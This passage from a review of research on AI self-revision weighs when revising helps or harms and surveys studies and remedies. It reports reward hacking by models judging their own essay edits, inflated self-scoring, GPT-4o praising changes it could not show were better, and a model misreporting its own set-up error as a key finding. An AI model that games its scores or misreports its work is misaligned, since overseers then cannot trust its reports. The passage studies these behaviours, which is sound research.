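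| Test | Fixed (f) | Spoiled (b) | Break-even | Claude's first accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.6 | 8.1 | 79.6 | 32.3 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 36.0 | 8.0 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| Multi-step facts (HotpotQA) | 52.1 | 6.7 | 88.6 | 88.3 |

Claude would gain almost 19 points on GPQA and less than half a point on each of the other two, even though it fixes a larger share of its mistakes on those two. Revision will therefore tend to look useful on a benchmark of hard questions and useless on one of questions the model can already answer.

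The last difference is how much computing each method uses. In CorrectBench, asking models to think step by step, with no revision, raised their school maths scores by 5.5 points, about as much as Chain-of-Verification or Self-Refine did. On a set of harder maths problems, the basic prompt scored 68.5% using 791 tokens, step-by-step reasoning scored 69.5% using 1,804, and RCI scored 70.2% using 1,780. Chain-of-Verification scored 75.0% using 2,019 tokens, so the extra computing can't explain all of its advantage. But a fair test of revision should compare it with a single attempt that can use the same number of tokens. Computing matters even more over several rounds, because it grows roughly in line with the number of rounds while the gains shrink, as *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* found for code.

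### What carries over to prose

Stav and colleagues didn't test long-form writing, and a paragraph usually has no single right version. The formula can still apply to a checklist of requirements because, as Reitich notes, it needs only a pass-or-fail rule that stays the same before and after the revision. Then a is the share of requirements the draft meets, f is the share of unmet requirements the revision fixes, and b is close to the break rate.

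Suppose a report meets 14 of 20 requirements. The research agents that Chen and colleagues tested had an average break rate of 13.0% after a vague request. At that rate, the revision would lose about two of the 14, so it would have to meet about two of the other six to keep the total at 14. This estimate is rough because the break rate also counts requirements that the revision still partly meets.

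Requirements also differ in importance. Losing the one figure that supports an argument may do more harm than adding a useful example does good. Zhang suggests giving each spoiled answer a weight, w, which changes the condition to a < f / (f + wb). If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, the model in the first example should revise only when its first accuracy is below 50%, instead of 67%. Zhang didn't test any weight other than 1, and for prose the right weight depends on who will read the text and why.

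The finding about checkability probably carries over too, at least in part. A model can check whether an essay is under the word limit, answers every part of the question and spells each name as the source does, much as it would check the conditions in a logic puzzle. Judging whether the essay is convincing is closer to the Codenames problem, because many versions would be acceptable and the model can nearly always think of another.

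The film-rating task from Tao and colleagues is perhaps the closest of these experiments to judging prose. Models were only 0.9 to 1.6 times as likely to change a wrong rating as a right one, so they were poor at telling which ratings were wrong. The original prompt asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, which may have encouraged changes. When the researchers told them to revise only if they found a specific error, they changed far fewer ratings and did less harm, but the revised ratings were still worse on average than the first ones.

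## When the model judges its own revisions

In a revision loop, the model can compare each new version with the old one, keep whichever it rates higher, and stop when it finds nothing left to improve. If its judgement were reliable, this would prevent most of the harm from over-revision. But after a request like "make this better", the model has to interpret "better" as well as write the revision. If it fails to identify what the draft lacks, it will probably miss the same problem in the revision.

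Suppose 40 of 100 revisions improve the draft and 60 make it worse by a similar amount. If the model accepts 80% of the good revisions and 20% of the bad ones, it keeps 32 good and 12 bad, so the texts get better overall. If it instead accepts 60% of the bad ones, it keeps 36 of them, and the texts get worse overall even though it checked every revision. Each bad revision it accepts also becomes the starting point for the next round.

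### Rising scores for the same translations

The two main studies of this problem date from 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own output. They define self-bias as

self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own output - the true score).

Six models translated 100 sentences into English from each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo). Each model then listed the errors in its translation, taking off 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, down to a minimum of -25. It revised the translation and kept the new version only if it gave that version a higher score. This continued for ten rounds.

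For most translations, the "true" score came from a program that compares each one with a reference version. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. The table shows the self-bias measured against the student's scores.

| Model | First translation | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
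| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student found no measurable improvement for any of the three, even though the models gave their translations higher and higher scores. GPT-3.5's bias grew the least, but it had little room to grow because it was already almost 20 on a 25-point scale. This means the model gave good marks to translations the student rated near the bottom.

One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" and scored it -11, as did the human rater. After two revisions, the translation read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", and "he added" had become "he elaborated". GPT-4 scored this version a perfect 0, while the human score was still -11.

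Something other than favouritism could explain this. Keeping a revision only when its score goes up would inflate the scores even if the judge were unbiased but inconsistent. If the quality never changed and the scores were normally distributed around the right value, the highest of eleven scores would be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average. Selection can't explain the bias in the first round, before the model had selected anything. But self-bias is defined without reference to anyone else's translations, so a model that scores all translations too high would also count as biased towards itself.

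Models made some progress when the faults were easy to see. In a task where each text had to include about 30 given concepts, GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first texts and 20% by the fifth round. After that it stopped improving, and its bias rose sharply. GPT-4 started at about 40% and was more biased in the early rounds, apparently because it had trouble spotting the few concepts still missing. So a model's judgement can be good enough at the start of a loop but fail later, when only the less obvious faults remain.

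### Essays that improved only for the judge

Reward hacking is when a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that this can happen while a model edits an essay, even when the model is not being trained.

The researchers started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model acted as both a judge, which scored each essay and suggested improvements, and an author, which revised it. Both roles used the same guidelines, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, and set scores from 1 to 10. The author revised each essay five times. They also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same guidelines. Three of these people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions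 from the same series.

When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores for the originals were similar to those from human raters. After the revisions, its scores were much higher than the human ones, and they stayed high in the last round while the human scores fell. The human raters agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but by less, and the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds.

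The researchers then asked a fresh copy of the model to score each essay without seeing the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so something about the conversation must have contributed to the problem. Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author misread the guidelines in the same way because they are the same model, but this explanation is incomplete because the fresh copy was also the same model.

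To test this, the researchers varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could each see. The judge's scores drifted away from the human scores when both roles saw one earlier round, and drifted further when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. This is strange because a judge with a different view of the history could still see that the author had followed its advice. With 23 essays, the test could also have missed a smaller gap.

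These judges had guidelines and sample essays with scores, far more than "make this better" provides, so a model with no guidelines might do worse. AI reviewers can also disagree with people even when they took no part in the revision. For example, they gave higher marks to paragraphs with added caveats, though human readers found those paragraphs harder to read. Using a fresh judge removes the influence of the conversation, but the judge may still share the writer's preferences.

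### Newer models and their own work

A model that overrates its revisions may also prefer its own writing to other people's. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* measures this by comparing scores. If GPT-4 gives its own summary of an article 3 out of 5 and gives Claude 2's summary 2, Claude's share is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and any share below 0.5 means that GPT-4 favoured itself. A low share alone doesn't show that GPT-4 was wrong, because its summary may have been better. GPT-4 may also write in a style that it would rate highly from any writer.

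A stronger test would also include human judgments of which text is better. If a model chose its own text when people preferred the other one, higher quality couldn't explain the choice.

Even if a model prefers its own writing, it's unclear how that would affect self-correction, because the model wrote both the draft and the revision. The risk of bias is greater when someone else wrote the draft. The model may then choose its own rewrite even if the person's paragraph is better, and report that it has improved the text.

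The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its set-up. Asking it to improve the write-up could have made this worse, since a clearer and more confident account of a false finding would look like an improvement.

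Models can do better when they have something to check their work against. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which AI agents wrote and reviewed machine-learning studies. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected something they had claimed before the study came out, making 32 such corrections in total. These agents could run code to check a result, and other agents reviewed their work, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found the same errors by rereading.

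### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* tested what happens when a model sets the standard, makes the changes and decides when to stop. Six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves in every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and wrote a draft, which it tested in conversations with a copy of itself that followed the draft. It then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared itself finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 adopted versions.

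The models had no goal in some runs, were asked to make themselves happier in others, and were asked to create better versions of themselves in the rest. In the last case, the instructions added that what "better" means "is entirely up to you to decide." Each model did three runs under each condition, for 54 runs in total.

The researcher then checked whether the changes in the "better version" runs made any difference. The model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, following the old prompt, compared the two answers in both orders without knowing which was which, and its choice counted only if it was the same each time. The researcher didn't test Gemini this way because its base model was no longer available.

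| Model | Runs it ended itself (of 9) | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 43.8% | - | - | - |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o adopted almost every revision it wrote. The researcher let one of its runs continue to version 101 to see whether the model would stop revising, and it didn't. GPT-4o justified adopting version 50 by calling it a "remarkable evolution", but the prompt kept the same eight sections, with words like "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". In all 20 comparisons, which covered changes from the first version to the 96th, its choice between the two answers depended on which it saw first.

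Grok-4 made smaller edits and described them just as generously. One edit only added "health literacy" to a list, and Grok-4 called it "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1 later judged that its own changes were more often harmful than helpful. Its prompts had grown from about 800 words to 2,400, and in a blind comparison it tended to prefer the shorter, more focused answers it gave under the older prompts. It could therefore recognize some of the damage it had missed while making the changes.

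The two Claude models stopped after about three versions on average, and by their own standard they had little to gain from continuing. Most of their successful changes came from the first prompt they wrote. In six comparisons involving their later changes, two results were better, two were worse and two showed no reliable difference.

The goal also seems to have affected whether models other than Claude stopped on their own. The Claude models always did. The others ended 9 of 12 runs themselves when they had no goal, 3 of 12 when trying to be happier, and 1 of 12 when trying to be better. A request to improve something may make a model less likely to decide that it is good enough, even though these instructions allowed the models to stop.

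More testing didn't reliably lead models to stop revising. The Claude models held 14 to 18 test conversations for each version and the two GPT models held fewer than three, which fits the idea that careful testing helps. But Grok reused its old test questions 37 times, far more than any other model, and never stopped when asked to improve. The researcher searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations and found no sign that any model considered that a difference between two answers might be due to chance.

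The study shows that GPT-4o kept approving changes whose benefits it couldn't detect in a blind comparison, but it doesn't show that the rewrites had no effect. The judge was GPT-4o itself, and it may have missed differences that another judge would have seen. In the "better version" runs, 78% of GPT-4o's test conversations were routine requests, such as explaining something, where a new system prompt may change very little. Each model and goal also had only three runs.

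Stopping early isn't proof of good judgement either, since the models in RefineBench often stopped while their answers still failed at least one requirement. When a model stops because it has found no faults, the answer may be finished, or the model may be unable to recognize the faults that remain.

### Training a model on its own revisions

Unreliable revisions can still be useful as training material. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used them at Anthropic to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. The first stage works like this:

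1. A model that has learned only to be helpful receives a request designed to draw out a harmful answer. In one example, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers choose one of 16 written principles at random, and the model critiques its answer on that basis. For example, it has to identify ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal.
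3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harmful content. In the example, it now advises against the hacking because it is an invasion of privacy.
4. The critique and revision continue for four rounds, with a new random choice of principle each time.
5. The researchers train another model on the revised answers from all four rounds, together with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the less harmful one, again using the written principles. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then train the assistant to get higher scores.

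The principles are broad and don't point to faults in particular answers, but they specify which quality to improve, which "make this better" doesn't. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions sometimes helped further, though this was harder to see by reading them. A preference model trained on human choices gave higher harmlessness scores after every round, but the researchers warn that such scores become less reliable towards the top of the range.

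"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tested whether the critique was necessary by having the model revise its answer directly. Critiques improved the harmlessness scores of small models' revisions but made almost no difference for large models. Saunders and colleagues found a different pattern with summaries, where the smallest models gained little from critiques and sometimes did worse with them. The tasks may explain the difference, since it's easy to see that instructions for hacking are harmful, while noticing what a summary leaves out requires a good understanding of the original.

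The researchers read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Apparently, a model can make a good change based on a faulty critique, or mostly ignore the critique and follow the instruction to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow and help it find subtler harms, though a critique that doesn't affect the revision wouldn't help much with either.

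Removing harmful content could also leave an answer empty. Helpfulness scores fell with each revision, but some of that drop is expected because refusing to help with a break-in is less helpful to the person who asked. The scores don't measure how much harmless, useful material the revisions also removed. Bai and colleagues read samples and report that the revised answers were rarely evasive and usually engaged with the subject. All the requests in this part of the work were meant to provoke harmful answers, so the result doesn't show what the procedure would do to a good answer to an innocent question.

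A vague standard can mislead human judges too. Crowdworkers contributed to the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier models by rewarding replies like "I can't answer that" for being harmless, which taught the models to give them. For the comparisons in this study, the researchers told the workers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one in which the model explained its objections.

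### Why the training can work anyway

Averaging probably explains much of the success, although Bai and colleagues don't put it this way. Suppose 80 of every 100 revisions make the answer less harmful and 20 make it more harmful by the same amount. Someone who needs one particular answer fixed has a one in five chance of getting a worse one. But a model trained on all the revisions learns mostly from what they have in common, and most of them reduce harm. The researchers had more than 730,000 revisions, four for each of about 183,000 requests, so there were enough for random mistakes to cancel out.

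The ordinary helpful answers in the training data also gave the model examples of what it should keep, which someone revising a single essay usually doesn't have.

The researchers also relied on crowdworkers, rather than the model, to judge the results. The crowdworkers compared the trained assistants in more than 18,000 pairs of answers. They judged the assistant trained only on revisions to be less harmful, but also less helpful, than one trained purely for helpfulness. The revision-only assistant was still more harmful than one trained on human feedback about both qualities. The assistants that also went through the second stage were less harmful than all three.

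Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most of the examples share. If nearly every revision added an unnecessary apology, the trained model would learn to apologize. Something similar happened when the researchers ran the second stage of training for too long. The assistant became too harsh in response to harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. This padding was a form of reward hacking, since it presumably raised the score without making the answers more useful.

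As one remedy, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help. They also found that the judging model was nearly always close to certain when it reasoned before choosing between two answers. Limiting its stated confidence to between 40% and 60% gave better results because it kept the training from treating every choice as beyond doubt.

Anthropic still uses a written constitution to train Claude, but its public descriptions don't make clear how much of the 2022 critique and revision step remains.

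## Ways to make revision more reliable

A revision can fail because the model lacks information about what the user wants, misses the fault, or changes text that was already good. Researchers have tried remedies for each problem, but a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

### Asking before editing

When someone types "make this better", the model can either guess what they want or ask them, and guesses are often wrong. *Edit Recommendation* tested eight models on real ChatGPT conversations, cut off just before the user requested a change, and had them predict the request. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 28% of the time with one guess and 47% with five.

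With five guesses, models predicted 57% of the requests that followed from the conversation, but only 18% of those that contained new information. For instance, one user wanted an email about a training session to say it could be held during the team's regular Monday meeting, which the conversation hadn't mentioned. A model couldn't be expected to guess this, but it could have asked whether anything was missing. The models in this test had to guess before the user complained, and even a vague complaint might narrow the possibilities a little.

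Asking helps only if the questions are good. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on professional writing tasks such as lesson plans. The assistant had the goal and the basic facts, but not the expert's procedure or the list of required content. It could ask up to five questions of a simulated user that had all of this information. GPT-4o then wrote the text, and another model scored it against a checklist.

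In the three areas with separate results, GPT-4o scored 0.40 to 0.46 (out of 1) when it wrote without asking anything, and 0.50 to 0.57 when it asked its own questions first. The best questions came from a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning that rewarded it whenever the answer to its question drew on the hidden information. This training raised its average score from 0.50 to 0.65. Training it on ready-made example conversations lowered the score to 0.46.

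The simulated user makes these results look better than they would be with real people. The checklist used for scoring came from the hidden requirements, so a broad question could get the simulated user to reveal part of it. One of the trained model's questions began "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which asks the user to do much of the planning. Someone who only feels that a draft isn't convincing may have no answer to such a question. The texts were also new drafts rather than revisions.

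People who can't describe a problem may still recognize a better version. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an email tool that offers several rewrites of a passage in different styles. Users said this was especially helpful when a passage felt awkward and they didn't know how to revise it. Tools can also ask closed-ended questions. The assistant in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) can use multiple-choice questions and sliders as well as text boxes.

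Questions take up users' time and can also make them less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement shown on the participant's screen. In one case, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves and, if they did, recommended one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

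| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People accepted more recommendations after answering questions, which was reasonable because the recommendations fitted their preferences better. But they also accepted more faulty ones. They accepted a faulty recommendation more often when the fault was in a part they had answered a question about (60%) than when it was in another part (43%), and they pointed out the fault less often (23% compared with 37%). Perhaps they assumed the assistant had already dealt with that part. The study didn't involve editing, but a writer who has just discussed a weak sentence with a model could easily make the same assumption.

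The companies' published guidelines allow for both asking and guessing. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". OpenAI's example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. A bad revision does less harm if the user still has the old draft, so a model could reasonably ask less often.

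The October 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on working out what people mean. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions as well as specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules. A user who wants questions before any editing should therefore ask for them.

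### Separating the search from the repair

A model that has to find, explain and fix a fault all at once may be bad at finding it. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) split these tasks into three separate steps. They worked on summaries that sometimes contained claims the source document didn't support.

1. Detect. A small model called MiniCheck compares each sentence of the summary with the source. If it finds no unsupported sentence, the summary stays as it is.
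2. Critique. For each sentence that MiniCheck flags, a model identifies the wrong words, explains the error and suggests a fix.
3. Refine. A model revises the summary using all of these comments, with instructions to change as little as possible.

The researchers also tried leaving out one or both of the first two steps. The table shows the percentage of 267 summaries that became more consistent with their source. No method made more than 2% of the summaries less consistent. More than half of the original summaries had no errors, so none of the percentages in the table could have come close to 100%.

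| Method | Llama 3 8B, specially trained | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refine only | 11 | 13 |
| Critique and refine | 1 | 25 |
| Detect and refine | 9 | 19 |
| Detect, critique and refine | 17 | 21 |

Llama's critiques were nearly useless when it had to decide whether each sentence was wrong, but they helped when MiniCheck, a separate detector, made that decision. GPT-4 did about as well without a separate detector, so a strong model may not need one. But it did much better with a critique or a detector than with only a general instruction to improve factual consistency.

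The extra steps take more computing, and the detector needs a source to check the text against. MiniCheck examines only the sentences in the summary, so it can flag one that the source doesn't support but can't detect a fact that the summary leaves out. It also can't judge whether a paragraph is convincing.

Tests, web searches and other outside checks have similar limits. Running the code helped most of the models in *RubricRefine*, but a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. For prose, the nearest equivalent is to check each figure against the writer's notes and each citation against its source. A search can supply evidence the draft lacks, but the research agents in Mr Dre could search the web and still often had weaker citations after revising.

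Giving the draft to the critic in a new conversation as someone else's work takes almost no effort and can also help, since models often challenge a claim more readily when it doesn't appear as part of their own reasoning. It won't help if the critic doesn't know what the text needs. The user then has to supply the requirements, which raised scores far more on RefineBench than revising without them. Someone with only a vague complaint probably doesn't have a list of requirements, but they can usually say who the text is for and what it should achieve.

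### Keeping the changes local

A model that correctly diagnoses the problem may still damage the rest of the text. Chen and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this with OpenAI's research agent and DR Tulu. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, which the agent then followed. In the other, a separate model with web search revised the report instead of the agent that wrote it. They expected the separate model to help because research agents learn to search and reason over many steps, not to make small edits.

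The table shows results on 75 questions when the feedback identified one missing item. It gives coverage and citation support as percentage-point changes from the first report. Citation support is the share of cited claims that their sources back up.

| Agent and method | Break rate | Coverage | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no fix | 29.6% | -3.7 | -22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | -26.3 |
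| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | -30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no fix | 25.6% | +0.6 | -4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | -8.4 |

Both methods preserved much more of the report. The separate reviser was a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, yet it kept more of the content than the agents that had done the research. But citations got worse with either method for OpenAI's agent, and only DR Tulu with an edit plan ended up with slightly better citation support than in its first report. Chen and colleagues don't fully understand why. Both methods made less difference with formatting requests. The break rate for OpenAI's agent fell from 19.1% to 14.5% with a plan and 16.8% with the reviser, and DR Tulu's barely changed.

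Neither test used vague feedback. If the user had written "make this better", GPT-4.1 would have had to decide what was wrong before it could write a plan. If it decided wrongly, a good plan would only help the agent carry out the wrong change.

Users can also make the correction themselves. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the user changes the wrong words in the model's answer and deletes any later text that depends on them. The model then continues from that point. This removes the mistake from the text the model reads, so the model can't copy it into the next version.

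The researchers first tested the method on maths, science, coding and logic questions, with another model playing the user. The table shows the percentage of GPQA science questions that two small models answered correctly at least once within nine revisions. In the middle method, the model received the edited answer as a chat message, along with the whole earlier conversation.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
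|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary chat feedback | 46.0 | 27.0 |
| Edited answer sent as a message | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| Continuing from the edited answer | 69.1 | 53.2 |

Most of the advantage over chat came from putting the correction into the text. Anyone can do this by editing a draft and pasting it back, even though most commercial providers don't let users continue from an edited answer. On maths problems, though, pasting the edited answer back made little difference.

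Editing in place also worked better than chat when the simulated user pointed out an error without saying how to fix it. Deleting a bad passage and asking for a new one may therefore be better than leaving it there and pointing out the problem.

Fifteen people who had each written at least one paper in English then used the method to improve a model's summaries of papers they knew. They tried chat, editing in place, and a free mix of the two. On average, they rated editing in place above chat on all five questions, with the largest difference in how tired they felt. They complained that, in chat, the model changed other parts of the summary and undid edits they had already accepted. The mix got the highest ratings, and participants described using chat to restructure the summary and then fixing the details by hand. These are opinions from a small group and don't show whether the finished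 summaries were more accurate.

The participants also pointed out that it's hard to edit a passage without knowing how to fix it, which is the main problem for someone with a vague complaint. Some noticed slight changes in the sentences after their edit, which is a risk of the method because the model rewrites everything from the edited point onwards.

### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train models to revise better. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found two reasons why showing a model many wrong answers followed by corrected ones works poorly.

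The first problem is that training changes the model's first answers, so its mistakes soon stop matching the ones in the training examples. One model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones.

The other reason is that the model can do well in training without learning to revise. If it gives its best answer first and then repeats it with trivial changes or none, the second answer will often be right. The examples don't reward it for looking for a mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to keep its first answer.

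Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, is a form of reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a correct second answer, but a penalty keeps its first answers close to what they were before training. It therefore has to improve its score mainly by revising.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the bonus is

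bonus = α × (score of the second answer - score of the first answer),

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Fixing a wrong answer earns α, spoiling a right one costs α, and leaving an answer as right or wrong as it was earns nothing extra.

The prompt for the second answer was close to vague feedback. The model was told that its solution might contain an error and was asked to correct it if so. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 maths problems, as percentages of all problems.

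| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers to leave alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The third row is the clearest case of a model that has learned not to revise. It didn't fix or spoil a single answer.

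Before SCoRe training, revising lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, revising raised it by 4.4. Nearly all of that change came from spoiling fewer right answers. The untrained model fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and spoiled 30% of its right ones, so by the break-even formula, revising could help only if its first accuracy was below 24%. After training, it fixed 14.5% and spoiled 2.3%, which raised the break-even point to 86%. In programming, Gemini 1.0 Pro also learned to fix more. It fixed 7.9% of all problems before training and 15.2% after, while the share it spoiled fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

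SCoRe needs an answer key or a set of tests during training, and there is no equivalent for a request like "make this essay better". Another model could score the revisions, but the trained model might then learn to make whatever changes raise the score, including adding unnecessary caveats. The researchers also trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

In 2025, training a small Qwen model to ask questions also worked better with rewards than with ready-made examples. But training can improve one skill at the expense of another. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to abandon wrong drafts, and it became worse at using correct ones.

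### What to do with a vague complaint

A writer can combine several of these remedies without special software. Suppose a colleague's only comment on the paragraph about the library's opening hours is that it is "not convincing". The easiest remedy is to ask the colleague which sentence they doubted and why. If the colleague can't say or isn't available, the writer can work through the four steps below with a model.

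The experiments support the individual steps, but they don't show how well the steps work together. The procedure takes time, so it's hardly worth using for a short email. It also depends on the writer's judgement, because a model will often carry out a mistaken request as readily as a good one.

1. Ask for a diagnosis and no editing. Start a new conversation, and give the model the paragraph, the notes and the purpose of the text. Ask it to quote each weak sentence, explain what is wrong, and point to anything in the notes that would fix it. Tell it that it may find nothing wrong, and that it should ask about anything the notes don't settle.

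2. Agree on the faults. The model might report that nothing in the paragraph connects the longer hours to the extra loans, and that the hourly counts in the notes do. It might also object that one autumn is too short a period. The writer can accept the first point and reject the second if the paragraph is only about that autumn. If nothing on the list seems to explain the complaint, ask for two or three versions of the weakest sentence. The writer's preference may reveal what was missing.

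3. Edit only the sentences concerned. Ask the model for replacements and paste them in by hand, so that it has no chance to rewrite the rest. Tell it that any new claim or caveat must come from the notes. In the library paragraph, this means changing the last sentence to say that the whole rise came between six and nine. For a long document, ask for a list of the planned edits first and approve them one by one.

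4. Compare the two versions. A word processor's compare function shows deleted text, which is easy to miss when reading only the new draft. Check that the agreed fault is gone, that the figures and sources are still there, and that no claim has become weaker or stronger without a reason. Read the new sentence as carefully as the others, even though the model wrote it to answer a fault that the writer had already discussed with it. If the new version isn't clearly better, keep the old one.
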